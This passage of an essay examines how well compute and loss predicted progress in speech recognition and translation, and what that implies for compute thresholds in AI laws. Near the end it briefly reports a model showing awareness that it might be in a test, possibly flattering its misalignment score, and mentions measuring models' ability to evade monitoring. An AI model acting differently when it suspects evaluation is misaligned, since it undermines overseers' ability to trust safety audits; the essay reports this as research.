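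The hours of speech available in each language were the worst predictor, with an R² of about 0.5 across languages. Radford and colleagues had found an R² of 0.83 for the same relationship in Whisper, with errors halving for every sixteenfold increase in hours. For speech translation, Whisper's R² was only 0.24, partly because of mislabelled data. Whisper had 9,000 hours labelled as Welsh speech with English translations, more than it had for French or Spanish, yet it translated Welsh badly. Most of those recordings were English speech with English captions, but a program had misclassified the speech as Welsh.

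Even model size is an imperfect predictor of error rates. When Chen and colleagues increased their speech recogniser from 9 to 18 billion parameters, its error rates on four tests changed by at most 0.6 percentage points, and two of them rose slightly. They used the same training settings for every size, so the largest model may have been poorly tuned. Size is even less reliable for comparing different systems. With one billion parameters, their recogniser made about half as many errors as Whisper in Japanese (7.8 percent against 15.1), but in Korean even the 18-billion-parameter version made more errors than Whisper, which has less than a tenth as many parameters.

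### Lower loss, worse translations

Most scaling laws predict loss, and people usually assume that lower loss means better output. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption for translation in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*. They pre-trained a 3-billion-parameter model on web text, stopping at various points, and trained each version further on parallel text.

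When the web text was split evenly between the two languages, BLEU rose steadily with more pre-training, and a curve fitted to the first four versions predicted the later versions' scores well. When the web text was all English and the task was translation into French, the curve no longer fit. With the smaller collections of parallel text, BLEU rose at first, then fluctuated and sometimes fell as pre-training went on, even though the loss on the translations kept improving smoothly.

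Loss and BLEU scores may not improve together because they measure different things. Loss measures how much probability the model gives each word of a correct translation when it is shown the correct words before it. BLEU scores a translation the model has written in full, with each word depending on the words it has already produced.

Which combinations would fail would have been hard to predict. English-to-French scores also departed from their curve after pre-training on German or Romanian alone, but not after pre-training on French alone. Scores for translation into German followed their curve with every kind of web text, even French or Romanian. When there was plenty of parallel text, pre-training hardly changed BLEU, so a forecast based on the number of operations used in pre-training would have wrongly predicted an improvement.

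Ghorbani and colleagues found a similar break as they made their models larger. Some of their English–German test texts had first been written in German, and professionals had translated them into English for the test. On these, larger models had both a lower loss and a higher BLEU score. On texts first written in English, the loss kept improving, but beyond a certain model size BLEU declined, and so did BLEURT, a newer metric that uses a neural network. The second result is more worrying, because people mostly give translation systems text in its original language. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that human translations are plainer than original writing, so a medium-sized model can already predict them well. This would explain why the scores levelled off, but not why they fell. The researchers did not ask human judges, so the larger models' translations may have been just as good but worded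 less like the reference.

### Moore's forecast of 2003

Long before these studies, the British speech researcher Roger Moore asked how much speech a recogniser would need to match a human listener. Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, took published error rates for broadcast news and extended the trend in a straight line, with each doubling of the data removing the same number of percentage points. In one set of results the word error rate was 20.7 percent with 33 hours of training speech and 18.0 percent with 123 hours. That is 2.7 points in 1.9 doublings, or 1.42 points for each. Getting from 18.0 to zero would then take 12.7 more doublings:

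123 × 2^12.7 ≈ 800,000 hours

Moore himself put the range from these results at 600,000 to 800,000 hours, and another set of results gave 3 to 10 million hours. He estimated that a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech and an eighty-year-old about 150,000. He concluded that more data alone would not be a satisfactory solution and that the field needed methods that learned more from each hour of speech.

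Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio fall inside the lower range, and about 438,000 of them are English speech with English transcripts. Its error rates are still well above zero, at 2.7 percent on clearly recorded audiobooks and an average of 12.8 percent on 13 other English tests. The best audiobook figure in Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 textbook is 1.4 percent. Zero was the wrong target, though, because people make mistakes too. Radford and colleagues sent 25 recordings of broadcasts, phone calls and meetings to professional transcription services. The four services that used only people beat Whisper by a fraction of a percentage point, and one that also used computers beat it by 1.15 points.

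I think it is mostly a coincidence that Moore's figure looks so accurate. He assumed that errors would fall in a straight line to zero, but Whisper's levelled off well above that. The first 54,000 hours of training data brought its average English error rate to 10.9 percent, and the remaining 627,000 lowered it by only one more percentage point. If Whisper is close to human transcribers, a much smaller collection would have come close too. Moore's claim about methods has held up better, since the deep networks of 2011 learned far more from each hour of speech than the Gaussian mixtures they replaced.

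### Equal scores, unequal recognisers

Suppose a forecaster had correctly predicted an error rate of 2.7 percent on audiobooks. Radford and colleagues compared two recognisers with exactly that score. One was Whisper, and the other was a version of wav2vec 2.0, an earlier network, which had learned to transcribe from audiobooks in the same collection as the test. The table gives their word error rates in percent:

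| Test | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audiobooks, clear recordings | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Sentences read aloud by volunteers | 29.9 | 9.0 |
| Telephone calls between strangers | 28.3 | 13.8 |
| Interviews with speakers of African American English | 35.6 | 16.2 |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 37.0 | 16.9 |
| Meetings, one distant microphone | 67.6 | 36.4 |
| Dinner parties | 65.8 | 25.5 |

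Across the 13 other tests, Whisper made 55 percent fewer errors. It had trained on a wide variety of recordings, but not on the collections that supplied these tests. This supports Church and Liberman's doubts about benchmarks. When the training and test material come from the same source, a high score may show only that the system performs well on that source.

Comparisons with people have the same problem. In 2015 Amodei and colleagues reported an error rate of 5.3 percent on these audiobooks for Deep Speech 2, against 5.8 percent for human transcribers, and suspected that a general-purpose recogniser had little room left to improve. Within seven years the best rate was 1.4 percent. But recognisers that were trained on the audiobooks and matched or beat a person on them made roughly twice as many errors as that person on other recordings. Radford and colleagues point out that people usually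 take such a test without training on similar recordings, while the machine has been trained on almost nothing else.

### Claims of human parity

Microsoft made the best-known claims that machines had matched people in speech recognition and translation. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) compared Microsoft's system with professional transcribers on the telephone calls from the 2000 test. The transcribers got 5.9 percent of the words wrong in calls between strangers and 11.3 percent in calls between friends and relatives. The system got 5.8 and 11.0 percent wrong.

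In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), IBM researchers disputed Microsoft's claim of human parity. Their own system had error rates of 5.5 and 10.3 percent, lower than those of both Microsoft's system and Microsoft's transcribers, but they said it had not reached parity either. They had asked expert transcribers to do a high-quality job, and these transcribers made fewer errors than Microsoft had reported for humans. The human error rate therefore depends on who the transcribers are and how much care they take. Microsoft's claim was unlikely to hold up under a better measurement, because it was based on differences of only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

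Two years later, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that its system translated news as well as professionals did, and clearly better than untrained volunteers recruited online. Läubli and colleagues answered that the result depended on how much text the judges saw, and that judges who read whole documents preferred the human translations. Judges who see one sentence at a time cannot notice when a translation changes a company's name from one sentence to the next, or uses the wrong pronoun for someone introduced earlier.

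*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) turned such objections into advice on testing. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) also re-examined claims that machines had surpassed human translators at the 2019 WMT competition. The rebuttals concern how good the human translators were and whether the judges could see the machines' remaining mistakes, and they don't refute the machines' progress.

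### Translation since 2025

The organisers of WMT have since adopted much stricter tests. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, gave systems whole documents originally written in the source language. For news, speech and social media, they used a program to pick the texts that looked hardest to translate. Professional annotators then marked the errors in translations for 15 language pairs.

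The human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, beat the other systems in 14. This is far better evidence than there was for the 2018 claim, because the judges worked with full documents and deliberately difficult text. But it compares machines only with the translators the organisers hired, and a more careful translator might do better, as IBM's transcribers did.

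In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic scores for all but one language pair, but human judges placed it considerably lower than the best systems. Even a correct forecast of its automatic scores would therefore have given too high an estimate of its translation quality. BLEU had earlier erred in the other direction by underrating rule-based systems.

The competition also revealed weaknesses that don't show in an average score. The best systems still had trouble with non-standard spelling, specialised terms and grammatical gender in some languages. Literary texts were the easiest to translate. Speech was the hardest, probably because of errors in the transcripts. These came from a later version of Whisper, which sometimes invented text or left out punctuation. In those cases the organisers had to use an older version.

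*WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced a broader task, with new directions from English into Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi, three small European languages, and instructions about how to translate each text. Some of that year's methods also make training compute less informative about scores. On the 2025 test, Wu and colleagues picked clearly better translations by voting between pairs of candidates than by marking each candidate separately. The improvement came from computation done when the system is used, which a count of training operations leaves out. Model size also mattered less than one might expect for judging translations. *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites the findings paper from WMT's 2026 task on automatic evaluation. That paper's title describes compact open models as competitive judges of quality.

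### Accents, noise and rare languages

Speech recognition is much more uneven. For African American English and dinner-party conversation, the error rates in Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 textbook are still the same as Whisper's. In the meetings, moving from headsets to one distant microphone more than doubled the errors. Background noise can also change which system is best. In quiet recordings, several recognisers trained on audiobooks beat Whisper. When Radford and colleagues added pub noise with more than a tenth of the speech's power, Whisper beat all of those recognisers.

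Larger models improve speech recognition most in languages with few recordings, but accuracy there starts low. In the 50 languages for which Chen and colleagues had less than 35 hours of speech each, going from one to nine billion parameters reduced the average word error rate from 59 to 45 percent, which is still almost one error for every two words. Size could not make up for a lack of translated examples, though. Their collection had only one hour of Japanese speech with English translations, and BLEU scores for that pair hardly rose as the models grew.

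Larger models' mistakes may also be harder to notice. Chen and colleagues played foreign speech to their recognisers and set them to transcribe it as English. Thirteen volunteers rated how much sense the resulting sentences made, from 1 to 5. The smallest model's output averaged 1.9, and the nine-billion-parameter model's averaged 4.8, but none of the sentences were what the speakers had said. Word error rate doesn't distinguish fluent inventions from obvious nonsense, though readers are far more likely to believe the inventions.

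Whether a larger model scores better can depend on how it is used. Chen and colleagues tested their recognisers on Quechua, a South American language that was absent from the training data. The largest model had 72 times as many parameters as the smallest, but it got 41.3 percent of the characters wrong, against 36.9 percent for the smallest. When they supplied three transcribed recordings along with each new one, the largest model's error rate fell to 28.1 percent and the smallest model's only to 34.5 percent. A forecaster who relied on the first test would have concluded that the extra parameters did not help with this language.

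## What the record says about judging capability and risk by compute today

Lawmakers in Europe, the United States and South Korea use training compute to decide which AI developers must follow extra safety rules. This approach depends on three assumptions: more training compute should lower a model's loss, a lower loss should make the model more capable, and a more capable model should be able to do more harm. The history of speech recognition and translation provides plenty of evidence on how compute relates to loss, less on how loss relates to capability, and almost none on how capability relates to harm.

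### The thresholds in law

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can argue that a model above this threshold does not pose such a risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users.

California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main run. Some duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so small companies avoid the heaviest paperwork.

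A draft bill circulating in the US Congress has a compute threshold of 10²⁵. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attributes the draft to the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic has publicly asked for this threshold since June 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's recent disclosures.

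| Law | Threshold | What a developer above it must do | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | Duties began in August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; large developers also publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks | In force since January 2026 |
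| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶, with other criteria | Assess and manage risks throughout the model's life | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Signed in December 2025; duties due to begin in January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans and safety tests to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |

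Apart from the EU's duties to test models and reduce risks, and similar duties in South Korea, most of these requirements concern disclosure. No law in the table bans training a model above a certain size.

### Why a rough filter can work

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer can work out the compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Outsiders can check the figure against records of chips and running time. Because training above a threshold is expensive, the duties fall mostly on companies that can afford them. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect guide to risk. They want regulators to use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and to choose precautions based on tests of the model itself.

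The calculation is easy. For most language models a good approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of training text

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion word pieces. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ training operations, above the EU's threshold and below California's.

The history of translation is weaker evidence against Heim and Koessler than it first appears. When Vaswani and colleagues compared seven systems on the German test, the systems' ranking by compute was almost unrelated to their scores. But all seven were strong systems, and the largest had used only 55 times as much compute as the smallest. A legal threshold has to sort everything from student projects to the models of the richest companies, which can differ in compute by a factor of many millions.

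The range makes a big difference. Suppose that a model's ability depends on the logarithm of its compute plus the quality of its method, and that a better or worse method typically matters as much as a threefold change in compute (0.5 on a scale of powers of ten). The correlation between compute and ability is then

s / √(s² + 0.5²)

where s measures how widely the models' compute is spread on the same scale. If compute typically differs from the average by a factor of 100, s is 2 and the correlation is 0.97. If it typically differs by a factor of two, s is 0.3 and the correlation drops to 0.51. The relationship is the same in both cases, yet it looks nearly perfect among all models and weak among close rivals.

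A compute threshold will therefore probably exclude most small models correctly but do little to distinguish between models near the line. This fits Heim and Koessler's advice to use compute as a first filter, since a first filter only has to exclude the small models. Their case weakens when a new method changes what many models can do with the same compute, because the legal threshold stays the same.

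### Hooker's case against fixed thresholds

Sara Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, made that objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is poorly understood and changes quickly, and that people who set thresholds assume they can predict which abilities appear at which scale. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger model released a year earlier, in 2023.

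The gap between the two models is smaller in operations than in parameters. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters as Llama, but Llama was trained on about 15 trillion word pieces and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, training Falcon took 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations and training Llama took 7 × 10²³, a ratio of about five. A fivefold reduction within a year is still enough to undermine a fixed compute threshold.

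The French results from 2017 show the problem even more clearly. A regulator who had set a threshold of 5 × 10¹⁹ operations based on the older systems would have included all of them but missed the larger Transformer, which performed best.

Hooker also points out that developers can improve a model after training, by letting it reason at length or use tools, without adding much training compute. Caputo (2025) makes a similar point in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* about the laws then being written. Those laws largely assumed that bigger pretraining runs would produce more advanced AI, but companies were already turning to reasoning at the time of use.

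She proposes a threshold that moves with the field, for instance by covering the models with the most compute in a given year, combined with other measures of risk. This keeps the number of regulated models manageable. But as the field grows, such a threshold can no longer cover some models that are as dangerous as before. If a certain level of skill in biology is dangerous, it is still dangerous when a hundred companies have models that reach it, but a rule that covers only the top ten models would then leave out most of those models.

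### How quickly a threshold ages

How fast a fixed compute threshold goes out of date depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates this by putting many tests on one scale. Its model gives each AI system an ability and each test a difficulty, and predicts a system's score from the gap between the two. Two systems that never took the same test can then be compared through other systems that share tests with both. The method does not assume anything about how ability grows with time or compute, so Ho and colleagues could use it to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls. They found that it falls about sixfold each year, which is faster than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

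At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today takes

10²⁶ / 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵

a year from now. It falls to 10²⁵ when 6^t = 10, which gives t = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. California's governor signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025. By January 2027, then, a developer could get from 10²⁵ operations roughly what took 10²⁶ when the law was signed. Anthropic's proposal to lower the line to 10²⁵ would about restore the level of ability that California's lawmakers chose, if that is what they meant to choose. With a threefold yearly gain, closer to earlier estimates, the same drift takes 25 months.

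The sixfold yearly figure becomes unreliable when extended far into the past or future. Negotiators agreed on the EU's 10²⁵ threshold in December 2023. Three years of sixfold improvement is a factor of 216, which would bring the equivalent down to less than 5 × 10²². That is below 10²³, the rough size at which the Commission begins to treat a model as general-purpose. The true figure is probably higher, because many improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, as the comparison of the Transformer with recurrent networks showed. A yearly factor measured on the largest models is therefore a poor guide to what someone can do with a small cluster.

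### Anthropic's models and the 10²⁶ line

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer provided a direct check on these estimates. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these were the most capable in the world when they came out. Outsiders had usually overestimated their compute. According to 机器之心, he also thought that a developer could stay at the frontier in future without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single run.

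Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply collected in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Kaplan's word "most" leaves room for the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. He guesses about 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5. If he is right, Anthropic's best models still fall under SB 53, while several slightly weaker ones do not. The company would remain a "frontier developer" because of the large models, but would have no legal duty to publish reports on the others.

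backslashN drew a gloomier conclusion about international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. If less compute is enough, more unmonitored clusters are large enough. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities take. With the threefold efficiency gain he infers for 2026, repeating Fable 5 would still need about 10²⁶ operations, which is a lot for a secret project.

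Compute is still important. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A single training run of 10²⁶ operations would use only a small share of this. An Nvidia H100 chip performs around 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so the run would take about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $140 million, or 1.4 percent of the quarter's spending. The rest goes on serving customers, experiments, generating training data and much else.

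Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how the experiments pay off:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In Tadepalli's equation, if AI assistants double the effective amount of research labour, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 46 percent. If research compute doubles too, the pace of progress doubles. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli attributes less than half of it to AI once he allows for the growth in research compute. The exponents are assumptions, though he says the result does not depend on the exact equation.

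Computing power helps researchers find better methods, as it did with HARPY and Deep Speech 2. The final system's operation count doesn't include the computing used to find those methods, so a threshold on single training runs misses it.

### When loss and capability part ways

If compute has become a poor guide, a regulator could measure a model's loss directly instead. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this in November. It published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of the company's own code, as a basis for limits that companies could share. A developer can measure loss after pretraining, before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

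Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures and a comparison that shows how much this leaves out. The table gives some of the numbers that 机器之心 reports. AECI is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. The two companies measured loss on different texts, so losses can be compared only within the same company.

| Model | Company | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
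| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The index rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 while the loss hardly changed, because the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was clearly more capable.

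Loss predicts capability much better among models that a single company trained at about the same time. For seven Claude models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased, ranking by loss gives the same order as ranking by AECI, except for one neighbouring pair. Similarly, forecasts in speech recognition and translation worked well within one design and badly across several. But the Claude models' loss and AECI were both improving month by month, so some of the agreement may only reflect the passage of time.

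The speed of change is just as hard to interpret. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Before February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by 0.156, some seven times faster. METR's range for the acceleration is four to ten times, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. If the part of the loss above the floor γ follows

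L − γ = k × C^(−β)

then the yearly fall in L is approximately

β × (L − γ) × yearly increase in ln C

When compute grows at a steady rate, the last factor stays the same and L − γ shrinks, so each year's improvement should be a little smaller than the previous year's.

Using the formula to work back from loss to compute shows how unusual the new rate is. For loss to fall seven times as fast, ln C must rise at least seven times as fast, where C is effective compute (operations adjusted for better methods). If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would now have to grow by 4⁷, or about 16,000 times a year, which is hard to believe. If it had been growing by only 50% a year, it would now have to grow by 1.5⁷, or about 17 times a year. A sixfold gain in efficiency and a threefold increase in operations would be enough.

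The old rate may therefore be the unusual one. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power more or less at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the published losses barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the bend in the curve is a measurement artefact. The test sample was small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces along the way. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend. gw's account seems the most natural explanation for much of the acceleration, though AI's help with research may also have contributed.

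Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was close to flat. In 2026 the loss dropped sharply, but the index kept to its trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a tentative explanation from METR researchers for the 2026 gap, which is that models differ in how well they use a longer answer, so a model can gain less from extra reasoning than its lower loss would suggest.

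A forecaster in 2023 who knew every future loss to three decimal places would still have been wrong about capabilities in both periods. An index also doesn't show which abilities will arrive when. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on OpenAI's graph.

### Where the comparison with speech and translation stops

Speech recognition and translation were unusually easy to study because scoring took little effort, data was plentiful and each system produced only one kind of output. A modern language model writes software, gives medical advice and operates other programs, and no single score covers all of that.

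Some of the history still applies, because most language models are Transformers, like today's translation systems, and there is little reason to think that compute affects loss differently in them. The history is less useful for reinforcement learning. The older systems learned almost entirely from speech and text that people had already produced, so the supply of recordings and translations limited them. A model that practises on problems with checkable answers is limited instead by how many good problems and reliable checks its developer can supply.

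The record contains almost nothing about harm. Word error rate and BLEU measure how useful a system is, and nobody in the contests asked what a bad actor could do with a better system. Halving a speech recogniser's errors makes it cheaper to search millions of intercepted phone calls. Whether a government does so depends on its laws and its access to the calls, which curves fitted to error rates don't take into account.

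In these fields, weak systems were also dangerous. A bad translation system can hurt someone by garbling the dose of a medicine. Greater ability lowers this kind of risk but raises the risk of misuse, so it was already too simple to assume that more capable translation systems were riskier.

Kaplan's post gives a recent example of the same complication. Anthropic audited four models that had gone through similar later training and scored them for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. 机器之心 reports that the scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the most capable. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, which could partly explain its good score. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. It covers how a model behaves when left to itself and does not measure how much damage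 a person could do with its help.

### Errors in both directions

A compute threshold misses a dangerous model when the developer trains efficiently, gets most of the ability from reinforcement learning, or relies on long reasoning when the model is used. A small model trained on specialised data can also fall below the threshold, which is why the 2023 US executive order set a much lower one for biology.

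A compute threshold also catches models that need no special attention. A company may use a lot of compute on an outdated design or on a model for a harmless purpose, and as chips get cheaper, more ordinary businesses will cross any fixed threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports a version of this complaint from Sacks, who puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He expects the costs to fall on smaller developers and help their richer competitors.

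His concern about small companies is reasonable, but Kaplan's figures cast doubt on his arithmetic. If most of the year's Claude models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold of 10²⁵ is less than ten times below them. Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ to protect start-ups would exempt most or all of the models that prompted the debate.

Both errors can grow at once. Better methods push dangerous abilities down below the line while cheaper hardware lifts harmless models above it. No choice of number fixes this, so the sensible number depends on what the law demands of those who cross it. Suppose that testing a model costs $5 million, that the harm it might do comes to $10 billion, and that testing would prevent half of such cases. Testing is worth the money if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds

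5 million / (0.5 × 10 billion) = 0.001

or one in a thousand. Notifying a regulator costs far less than that, so a low threshold is easy to defend for notification even if nearly every model it catches turns out to be harmless. A duty that delayed a release by a year would cost much more, and would need better evidence than an operation count. The EU's system is the more forgiving of the two main laws here, because the Commission can correct individual mistakes on either side of its line. Under SB 53 a model at 9 × 10²⁵ operations is simply outside the definition.

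### Other things to measure

Tests of harmful ability come closest to measuring what the laws address. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, describes one design. Novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps in, for example, a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and testers compare the two groups' success rates. If 10 percent succeed without the model and 30 percent with it, the model has tripled the success rate. The test is still a simulation, but it measures a change in what people can do, which no loss or operation count does. Such tests are slow and expensive and require a finished model, so a quick, inexpensive filter is still useful for deciding which models to test.

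Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and add measures of what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He warns that a hard limit on loss alone might push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, where a badly designed reward can teach bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies also publish how much of their research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute.

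Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, with its purpose and chip-hours, and publish the totals. In their illustration, a company that is racing spends 66 percent of its compute on making models more capable, while one that has agreed to slow down spends 20 percent. The totals would include the experiments that a limit on single runs misses. Identifying capabilities research would be difficult, because a company under pressure would be tempted to label it as something else. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic scheme is not robust enough against cheating, but estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent.

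DARPA's old contests differ most from the tests regulators need now in how participants are tempted to cheat. Entrants wanted the highest score, so Charles Wayne's programme mainly had to stop them from exaggerating. A developer that faces a legal limit gains from a low score. Kaplan points out that companies can make their pretraining loss look worse with almost no downside, for instance by changing how training ends, because customers never see it. To look worse on a broad test of ability, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. Hidden tests guard against exaggeration, but to detect a developer holding back, evaluators need access to the models that the company uses itself. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes principles for legislation from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including a requirement for evaluators inside the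 companies with access like an employee's.
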